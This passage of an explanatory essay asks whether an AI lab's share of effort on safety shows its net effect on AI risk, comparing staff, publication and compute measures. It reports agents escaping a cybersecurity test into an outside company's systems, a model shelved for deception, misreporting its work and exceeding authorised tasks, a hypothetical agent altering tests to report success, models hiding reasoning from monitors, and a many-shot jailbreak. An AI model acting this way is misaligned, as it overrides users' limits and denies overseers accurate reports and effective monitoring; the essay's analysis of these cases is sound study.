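# Does the share of effort an AI lab spends on safety show its net effect on AI risk?

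## What are a lab's safety share and its net effect on risk?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them warn that such systems could do great harm, and they employ people to prevent it. A company's *safety share* is the fraction of its effort that goes to this work, measured in staff, money, computing power or publications. Its *net effect on risk* is how much higher or lower the risk from AI is than it would be if the company had never existed. People who ask about the share mostly want to know the net effect, but nobody can look that up.

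People ask about a lab's safety share for different reasons. Someone with a job offer wants to know whether the work will do any good. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained his move from a grant-maker to the company behind the Claude models and gave his views on safety-minded people who take such jobs. A donor to safety research has to guess how much of that research the companies would pay for anyway. Investors have had a stake in the matter since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They may see a large safety effort as a cost or as insurance. A legislator might wonder whether to make companies publish their safety share, or even to set a minimum. All of them are asking much the same question, which is how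 much of its effort a company that says it cares about safety puts into it.

Public statements about how much effort labs spend on safety are imprecise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company has always given a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) looked at staffing across the industry and wrote that investment in safety roles resembled "a rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since Amodei was writing about one company and Olson about several. The size of any such fraction also depends heavily on which work one counts.

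### Safety work, capabilities work and joint work

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. People in the field call these companies "labs" even though they sell products to customers.

*Safety work* is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and it includes several different jobs. Alignment researchers try to make a model behave in line with human values and intentions, for instance by training it to admit when it does not know an answer instead of inventing one. Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a model, which is hard because a model is a vast set of numbers adjusted by training, not written by a programmer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the task to reverse-engineering an unknown and possibly unsafe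 computer program. Anthropic hopes researchers will one day be able to tell from the inside whether a model is well behaved or only "playing along" with its tests.

Safeguards are barriers a lab puts around a model to stop misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. Testing means finding out what harm a model can do, or is inclined to do, before it does any. One method is the honeypot, a test in which researchers give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Security means preventing theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for this purpose, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

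Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide safety research differently, into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment, and systemic safety (addressing dangers from the wider setting, such as malicious uses of AI). They also use "AI security" for research on models that withstand adversaries, which is different from keeping a model's weights secure. Anyone counting safety staff has to choose a list of areas first.

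*Capabilities work* aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Three kinds of team do much of this work. Pre-training teams run the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning teams then have the model practise tasks and reward it for success, and inference teams make the finished model faster and cheaper to run. Anthropic says that capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task, and that it generally does not publish such work because it does not want to speed up the field.

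*Joint work* serves both safety and capabilities, so how to count it is a matter of choice. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The lab trains a separate scoring model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the original model to give answers that score well. The same procedure can teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and to write a better summary, depending on which answers the raters prefer.

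Anthropic classes methods like this one as "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. These are often commercially valuable too. It separates them from "alignment science", which studies whether the methods work and where they fail. The company acknowledges that safety researchers disagree about whether RLHF "really" was safety research, but maintains that it was. Hendrycks and Mazeika are warier. They point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences can amount to making a model more intelligent in general. Some people at the labs go further and say that safety work and capabilities work cannot be separated at all.

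How a lab classifies joint work can affect its safety share more than anything else in the count. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 do work everyone would call safety, 700 do work everyone would call capabilities, and 200 do joint work. Without anyone changing jobs, the lab could honestly report a safety share of 10% by counting the joint work as capabilities or 30% by counting it as safety.

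### An input and an outcome

Even a share that everyone agreed on would be an *input*, a fact about what goes into a company. The net effect on risk is an *outcome*, a fact about what happens in the world because the company is there. As a subtraction it looks like this:

net effect = (risk with the lab) − (risk without the lab)

A negative result means the lab makes the world safer, and a positive result means it makes the world more dangerous. "Risk" here means the chance of serious harm from AI anywhere, including harm from other companies' models.

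Labs make claims about their net effect on risk as well as about their safety effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the thinking behind Anthropic, which was that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He expects this to happen partly through other companies, which would copy its published methods and match its practices to compete for staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also grants that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's example draws others into racing towards superintelligence too. They disagree about Anthropic's net effect on risk, and knowing how many of its staff work on safety would not settle that.

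The net effect is hard to estimate because the term on the right is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the lab. If the lab did not exist, some of its researchers would join competitors and some might do safety research at a university. Its investors would put their money elsewhere, perhaps into another lab, and its customers would buy a different model. The risk without the lab is therefore not simply today's risk minus the risk from the lab's own models. Nobody can observe that other world, so every figure for the net effect is partly a guess.

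Anthropic's staff changes in late 2026 show that a lab's safety share can rise well before risk falls. Mathur reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. By almost any measure, its safety share rose as soon as these people moved. Their new work reduces risk only later, if they find something that works and the company uses it. Some of the effect may also come from the work they stopped doing, since a pre-training team that loses its senior people presumably moves more slowly.

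Safety staff are also only one of many influences on risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika list a safety team's headcount and computing power among the factors that shape whether a complex system fails. Their list also includes the attitudes of the people who build the system, the cost of adding safety features, what the field rewards, the judgement of leaders, pressure from competitors, and regulation. They suggest measuring the outcome itself in "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. A 90% success rate gives one nine and 99.99% gives four, and each further nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. This formula doesn't include headcount, and ten more researchers might add a nine or have no effect.

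Cars illustrate the difference between a lab's safety share and its net effect on risk. Suppose that one car maker spends 10% of its engineering budget on safety and another spends 3%. Those shares are relevant to which company is better for deaths on the road, but they leave out a great deal. The first company may sell heavy, fast cars that protect the people inside and kill pedestrians. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who use driving as one of their examples, break risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A driver can reduce the risk by going more slowly, choosing less dangerous roads or wearing a seatbelt. A safety engineer can improve the belt and perhaps the brakes, but how fast the car goes, and where, depends mostly on other people.

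The first company's net effect on road deaths also depends on the counterfactual, which the 10% doesn't measure. If the company closed tomorrow, most of its customers would buy another make, so the safety of the other makes matters. So does what they have learned from the company. A better seatbelt that competitors copy saves people in cars the company never sold, but a successful advertising campaign about acceleration may lead competitors to make less safe cars.

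The comparison makes a lab's effect on AI risk look easier to measure than it is. Road deaths happen every year and governments count them, so a researcher can check whether a new kind of seat belt worked. The harms that worry AI safety researchers most are catastrophes that have not happened and might leave no chance to try again. There is no annual count to show a lab's net effect on that kind of risk, which is a large part of why people use the safety share instead.

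### Differential progress

Many researchers who think about AI risk care less about the amount of safety or capabilities work than about progress in safety relative to progress in capabilities, which they call *differential progress*. EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines the term more generally as speeding up progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called his version differential technological development. He offered it as an alternative to slowing down all technology. He argued that some technologies add to the danger and others reduce it, so people should treat them differently and pay attention to the order in which they arrive. *Differential technology development*, a later paper that adapts his proposal, gives low-emission technology as an everyday example. A wind turbine generates electricity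 with less harm than a coal plant, and a government that favours turbines changes the order in which technologies arrive without giving up electricity. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI. According to LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, they proposed that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI people develop is safe.

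A made-up example shows why the order matters. Suppose engineers are two years away from building a certain dangerous kind of model and three years away from knowing how to control it. The world would then have the model for a year without the means to control it. Research that brings the control forward by a year closes this gap. But if the same research also helps engineers build the model a year sooner, the one-year gap remains and starts a year earlier, even though safety has advanced just as much.

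When safety work also makes a model more capable in general, Hendrycks and Mazeika call that side effect a *capabilities externality*. They consider the effect of capability on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model may avoid mistakes that a less intelligent one would make, but may also do more damage in the wrong hands or with the wrong goals. They therefore ask researchers who claim an advance in safety to measure how much their method improved both safety and general capability, and to show that the balance between them got better.

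A lab can improve that balance by speeding up safety work or by slowing capabilities, and labs have at different times endorsed both. In 2023 Anthropic said a key goal was to "differentially accelerate" safety work. By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that investment in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. Ortutay reports that in November he proposed a legal block on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Such a delay can shift the balance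 without moving anyone between teams, in which case a count of safety staff would not reflect it.

The safety share is easy to confuse with differential progress because both compare safety with capabilities. The share compares the effort one lab puts into each, while differential progress compares the results. A small team may solve an important problem, and a large one may spend years on something that turns out not to help. The results that matter for risk are those of the whole field, including whatever competitors do with the time when one lab slows down.

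Whether to judge a lab by its safety share therefore depends on three questions. Can anyone inside or outside the lab measure the share well enough to compare two labs? Does a larger share predict a better net effect on risk? If the share is a poor guide to the net effect, what would be a better one?

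## How large is the safety share, and can outsiders measure it?

In early 2026, while preparing a column on AI staffing, Parmy Olson asked the labs how many people they employed on safety, and they declined to tell her. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a lab's safety share from public sources, such as its employees' LinkedIn profiles, its research papers and its accounts. Anthropic has since published a figure for its computing power, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

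### Counting staff

In a column republished by Mint, Olson used data from Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business information from the web. The firm found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It estimated that the four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so their combined safety share was about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

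Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, to include aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and trying to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The search also covered anyone who might belong on the list, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

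This method can undercount or overcount safety staff. Olson grants that it probably missed some relevant staff, and a researcher with no public profile would be easy to miss. It could also overcount, because someone who collects a bug bounty may not work for the lab, although Olson describes all 373 as working on safety full time.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all replied that the estimates were too low, and all again declined to give their own figures. xAI did not respond. OpenAI said that it had large and growing safety teams, and DeepMind said that it had an "extensive team" across the company. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, which is an argument about joint work. It also said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This second claim disputes the count itself, and Anthropic could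 have settled it by giving its own figure.

Even if Glass.ai missed many safety staff, it is fairly safe to say that people with dedicated safety jobs were a small minority at the four labs in early 2026. If the firm missed half of them, the true share was still only about 7%. A 10% share would have required some 1,100 safety staff, about three times as many as the firm found.

Comparing one lab with another is much harder. A lab whose employees keep detailed LinkedIn profiles will seem to have more safety staff than one whose employees all have the title "member of technical staff". If the safety share is measured as a share of all employees, a lab that hires 500 salespeople lowers it without changing its research. Anthropic's figure of 119 is also out of date, since it predates the staff moves of late 2026.

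Olson thinks the labs' silence is a sign that safety may not be the priority they claim. That seems a weak inference, since she also describes the labs as secretive about nearly everything, including how they build their models and what data they use. She also notes that roughly a dozen people out of a workforce of about 4,000, or 0.3%, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding. She uses this to show that technology companies can win a lot of praise for a small humanitarian effort. But the work earned DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize, so the example also suggests that research shouldn't be judged by the number of people who do it.

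### Counting publications

Publications are easier to count than staff, because labs put them online with titles and dates. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but DeepMind's index started only in 2023. Finke had one of Google's Gemini models estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share of its output changed over time.

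The curves did not match the labs' reputations. Anthropic's safety share fell, a trend Finke called "very robust", while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic by their current output alone might rank them equally.

At least part of Anthropic's decline has a simpler explanation. A reader commented on Finke's analysis that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke accepted this and said the analysis would need a second version. If Anthropic's researchers put more and more of their safety posts on that blog, this method would show a falling share even if they wrote more about safety every year. Finke had also suggested that the safety work might not have shrunk, and that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had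 just become more vocal.

Another objection, which applies to all three labs, is that frontier labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't see most of the work they would want to compare safety with. Finke had expected labs to publish successful results after about six months, but was told in the comments that they rarely do, although many still publish safety work, including the commercially useful kind. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research that is unrelated to its Gemini models and that it is free to publish, which makes safety a smaller part of its published work than it would otherwise be.

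This objection fits what the labs themselves say. If it is right, a count of publications will usually overstate the share of frontier research that goes to safety. The effect should be especially strong at Anthropic, because its policy is to keep most capabilities research private. The more strictly a lab follows such a policy, the higher the safety share of its publications, regardless of how its researchers divide their time.

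Finke acknowledged another weakness in the analysis, which gives every item equal weight. A short blog post counts as much as a paper that took twenty people a year, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does. Finke suggested using preprints, which are research papers posted before formal review, and perhaps weighting them by number of authors. That would be fairer, but it would still miss anything the labs don't publish.

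An older study of the whole field, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that only about 2% of AI research was on safety, Semafor reported. The share was 5% among the 172,621 papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% in China. The study used a broad definition of safety that went beyond existential risks, so a narrower one would have given lower figures. It also found that the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

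The 2% figure, which people still quote, covers a period that ended before most of today's frontier models existed. It is also of very little use for judging the labs, because the study relied on published papers, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did not show up as a major contributor to AI research.

### Looking for safety in the accounts

Financial accounts show more of a company's effort than its blog does, but they don't list safety separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, of which 42% went on computing power for research and development (R&D), 28% on computing power to run models for customers, and 30% on staff and everything else. R&D computing power took 45% of MiniMax's spending in the first nine months of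 the year and 59% of Z.ai's in the first six. Safety researchers' salaries are part of the staff costs, and the cost of their experiments is included in R&D computing, along with the training runs for the next model.

Epoch took its Chinese figures from both companies' share-listing documents. For Anthropic it had to rely on press reports, and it called the results "somewhat speculative". A draft of Anthropic's prospectus later gave revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). These figures imply costs of about $12.7 billion. If outsiders can misjudge a company's total spending by $3 billion, they are very unlikely to be able to work out a small part of it.

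In the draft prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research, even though a company selling shares has to tell investors a good deal about its costs. It told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (2026), it also called the work "resource-intensive".

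Anthropic made its IPO filing public in October. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the company's three main costs as serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the computing bill, or about two thirds, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI has filed confidentially and postponed its listing until 2027, so investors cannot yet compare the two companies even this roughly.

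### Counting computing power

Anthropic had published a more useful figure a few weeks before the public filing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) sets out three measures that the company thinks would help the public follow AI development, including how a lab divides its computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. The week ran from 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

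Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A researcher might spend months studying a finished frontier model with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. A lab could therefore have a fifth of its researchers on safety and still use only 6% of its research computing power for it.

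The safety share also depends on which week is measured. When a lab starts a large training run, its safety share by computing power falls that day, even if every safety experiment continues as before. One week in July therefore cannot show whether 6% is typical for Anthropic. The company says it will publish these measures regularly, which would help.

The 6% is also a fraction of research computing power only. If about two thirds of Anthropic's computing bill goes on research and internal use, safety work accounts for roughly 4% of the whole bill, or about $360 million in half a year. This estimate is crude because it applies a figure from one week in July to the previous six months and counts Anthropic's everyday use of Claude as research. Still, it suggests that safety computing is a small part of the company's total spending, though far larger than any university department's budget.

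Despite its limits, this is a record of what a lab did, whereas OpenAI's best-known figure of the same kind was a 2023 promise to use 20% of its computing power for safety research.

### When AI agents do the research

Headcount is a sensible measure of research only while people do most of it. At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Business Today, "led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time.

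OpenAI appears to be going the same way. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it grows eightfold in three months, faster than any company hires. Outsiders cannot tell from this growth rate whether the agents are mostly helping safety researchers or the people who build the next model.

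Headcounts can miss safety work done by AI agents. In a safety project from April 2026, Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended research problem and left them to propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, in 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. The Next Web calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns a single problem. But a headcount based on LinkedIn, such as Glass.ai's, would not include the agents, and $18,000 would be too small to notice in a computing bill that runs to billions.

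In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking, among other things, the capital share of AI R&D spending, meaning the part spent on computing power and other equipment rather than on people. As this share grows, headcount reflects less of what a lab does. The researchers also worry that existing data cannot show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Outsiders would not know if a lab kept the same proportion of its staff on safety but assigned nearly all of its AI agents to capabilities work.

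Anthropic's 12% is one measure of the safety share, for one lab in one week. It might mean that safety researchers there use agents more heavily than their colleagues do, or only that the largest training runs, which take up much of the ordinary research budget, do not count as research carried out by agents. The company says other labs could publish comparable measures, and it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor its own.

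Others want labs to go further. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI R&D, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. The main aim is to make it possible to slow AI development, but the reports would also show outsiders what share of computing power goes to safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this might work. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including the hours it took and details such as the user, the model and the type of work. The jobs would then be sorted into capabilities work and other work, and the company would publish the totals.

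In a shorter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean give an example of such a report. Capabilities R&D takes 64% of the computing power, other R&D 4%, customers 19% and idle chips 7%. A further 4% goes to safeguard classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. If all the other R&D is safety research, safety gets about 6% of the computing power used for R&D. If the classifiers count too, it gets 8% of all the computing power. Classifiers run whenever customers use the model, so a lab that counted them could raise its safety share by selling more.

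Sorting jobs into safety and capabilities would be difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for anyone to classify every activity correctly. They prefer a rule that counts doubtful work as capabilities, since a company under pressure would otherwise relabel its capabilities work as safety. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. Both choices make sense for limiting capabilities work, but they would make a measured safety share too low, because they leave out most work that serves both purposes and much of the safety research done without large experiments.

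The AI Futures Project, which also published Lifland, Larsen and Dean's proposals, suggests a way round this problem. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that labs spend a minimum amount of computing power on safety and publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety, because a lab would have little reason to do secret capabilities work if its competitors could read the results.

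Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit an audit's error to about 6% when companies are trying hard to cheat. If they mean six percentage points of a lab's computing power, auditors could tell whether capabilities research takes 64% or 20%. But that accuracy would not help much with measuring safety research, which takes only about 6% of research computing power at Anthropic.

### One lab counted nine ways

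These measures can differ widely. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 800 are researchers. Among the researchers, 80 do work that everyone would call safety, 120 do joint work and 600 do capabilities work. Another 40 employees outside research handle security and misuse, so the lab has 120 safety staff if they are counted with the 80 safety researchers. An outside firm that searches the web finds only 60 of those 120.

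The lab spends $5 billion a year. Research computing power costs $2.5 billion, computing power for customers $1 billion, staff $1 billion and everything else $500 million. Safety experiments use $100 million of the research computing power, and AI agents use $500 million of it, including $60 million for safety. The 120 safety staff cost another $60 million, at the same average cost per person as other staff.

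In the same year the lab publishes 40 papers and posts, of which 24 are about safety. It puts 14 of the safety posts on a separate blog and everything else on its main website.

| What someone counts | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff visible online | 60 of 2,000 employees | 3% |
| All safety staff | 120 of 2,000 employees | 6% |
| Researchers, with joint work as capabilities | 80 of 800 | 10% |
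| Researchers, with joint work as safety | 200 of 800 | 25% |
| Publications on the main website | 10 of 26 | 38% |
| All publications | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| All spending | $160 million of $5 billion | 3% |
| Research computing power | $100 million of $2.5 billion | 4% |
| Computing power for research by agents | $60 million of $500 million | 12% |

The first figure is wrong because the web search missed half of the safety staff. The others are accurate and range from 3% to 60%, so a critic quoting the lab's spending and an admirer quoting its publications could both be telling the truth. If the lab published 60 more papers on its capabilities research, its safety share by publications would drop from 60% to 24%, although its researchers would be doing the same work.

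Suppose the lab hires nobody the next year but buys another $180 million of computing power for agents that do safety research. Safety's share of research computing power rises from 4% to about 10%. Its share of headcount stays at 6%, so anyone who counted only staff would miss the change.

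## Why do labs say that safety and capabilities work cannot be separated?

Anthropic responded to Glass.ai's headcount by saying that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. People at Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar claims, some of them stronger, since at least 2023. If the strongest claims are right, even an auditor with full access to a lab's records couldn't work out what share of the lab's effort goes to safety.

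In 2023 OpenAI set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that "it's a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". OpenAI said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should still rise, in effect calling for differential progress.

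Anthropic made a narrower claim in the same year, saying that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier models. Nick Joseph, then the company's head of training, went further in 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the argument that people worried about AI shouldn't take capabilities jobs, because faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems. Joseph replied that he thought of safety and capabilities as "really intertwined", not as separate tracks racing each other.

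Two of OpenAI's leaders expressed a similar view in September 2026. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that its concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". Greg Brockman, its president, told the technology newsletter Stratechery that OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements" and wants to advance them together (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

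Labs mean two different things when they say that safety and capabilities work cannot be separated. A safety researcher may need a strong model that somebody else has built, or a single piece of work may make a model both safer and more capable. The labs give examples of both, but only the second makes it hard to count the work as either safety or capabilities.

### Safety problems that need strong models

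Joseph's main example was a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. One of Anthropic's safety teams found that it could reliably jailbreak models by filling a very long prompt with examples. This attack became possible only when advances in capabilities let models take in enough text at once, so the team needed Anthropic's long-context models to study it.

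Anthropic gives further reasons for working at the frontier. It thinks many of the most serious problems may appear only in models close to human level. Some safety methods also work only with large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which an AI system gives the feedback that trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic thinks that renting another company's model, as customers do, would not be enough for safety researchers, because interpretability and experiments with training require a model developed in-house.

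Wiblin asked why Anthropic should train Claude 4 when researchers still had so much to learn from Claude 3. Joseph agreed that there was plenty to do with existing models. But he expected safety research to become better targeted as AGI came closer, and he wanted researchers to be ready to make good use of the last, short period before it arrived.

This is a reasonable argument for having a frontier model to study, but it doesn't make training that model safety work, just as a hospital's need for electricity doesn't make generating it medical care. A lab can also study a strong model without selling it. Anthropic did this after training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when it put safety research ahead of a public release.

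### Training that shapes ability and conduct together

In other cases, the same training makes a model more capable and changes how it behaves. Pachocki describes a common method in which a lab adds rules of conduct to reinforcement learning. The model practises a task, and a grader, usually another AI, checks whether its actions fit a written specification. Suppose an agent has to repair a company's software. It gains reward if the software works and loses some if it read files without permission. Each adjustment to the model reflects both results, so nobody could say what fraction of the computing power was used to teach good conduct.

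The method can also partly fail. Pachocki cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly outside their task.

Labs can also shape a model's conduct in a separate stage of training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments in which researchers trained a model on fictional scenarios where an AI chooses the aligned action. This stage came after pre-training and before "capabilities-focused RL" (reinforcement learning). Because the stage was separate, anyone with the training logs could measure how much computing power it used. Whether a lab can separate safety training from capabilities training therefore depends partly on how it arranges the process.

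### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A model that games its tests is both unsafe and less useful. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make some software pass a set of checks, and the agent alters the checks instead. The programmer still has broken software, and the lab has a model that evades its instructions and reports success. Training the model to stop doing this would help the programmer and reduce the danger.

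OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, but shelved the release in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

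This supports Brockman's description of safety as a requirement. A failure in alignment tests kept a product off the market, and few businesses would want an agent that misreports its own work. The people who worked on alignment were therefore also helping OpenAI make a product it could sell.

But the same model is also good evidence that safety and capability are not one thing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. OpenAI had tested both its ability and its conduct, and found that its conduct had got worse as its ability improved. Jain said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The difficulty was to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting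 it push through obstacles. OpenAI would not have faced this trade-off if safety and capability always rose together.

### Capable models that check other models

Labs also use capable models for safety work. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives several examples. The company found that AI-written criticism helps people notice flaws in a model's answers, and it has used GPT-4 to develop content policies and make moderation decisions. It also used the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment.

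Pachocki's example is chain-of-thought monitoring. A *chain of thought* is the text in which a reasoning model works towards its answer. During training, OpenAI tries to reward the result and not this text, so the model has no direct incentive to hide any bad intentions when writing it. A monitor can then check the text for them. Monitoring became a serious safety tool only when capabilities researchers built models that did much of their reasoning in words. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to avoid later pressure to train the text itself.

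Further progress in capabilities is making the tool less reliable. Pachocki writes that newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without putting that reasoning into words. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed up with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. Safety and capabilities are intertwined here, but the example is hardly reassuring, because the same line of research that let safety teams monitor the models is now making them harder to monitor.

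Security is a simpler case, because a model that is better at breaking into computers is also better at finding weaknesses before attackers do. Brockman said that OpenAI had used GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, to find weaknesses in its own systems and help repair them. Still, training a model to hack well and using it to protect a network are different jobs, and a lab could record the staff and computing power used for each.

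### Shared people and equipment

Safety staff sometimes do capabilities work themselves. Before Anthropic launched its Opus model, several problems came up at once, and Joseph's team had nobody free for a critical research project, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help. Perez and most of his team spent the next two weeks on the project. Joseph took this as a sign that the safety team also thought Anthropic needed to stay at the frontier. Staff counts can miss this kind of shift, because the team's job titles would have stayed the same throughout.

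Safety and capabilities researchers also share equipment. Labs train and test agents inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Brockman said that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a more secure one because they expected models with strong hacking skills. A more secure sandbox better protects outside systems and lets capabilities researchers train stronger agents with less worry. Joseph was hiring performance engineers, who make AI chips run more efficiently. If they speed up a cluster by 10%, the interpretability team and the pre-training team can both run more experiments.

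Sharing chips and engineers is probably the weakest reason for calling safety and capabilities work inseparable. A lab could divide their cost by the computing hours that each kind of research uses, much as a firm divides the rent on a shared building by the floor space that each department occupies.

### "Correlated" and "inseparable"

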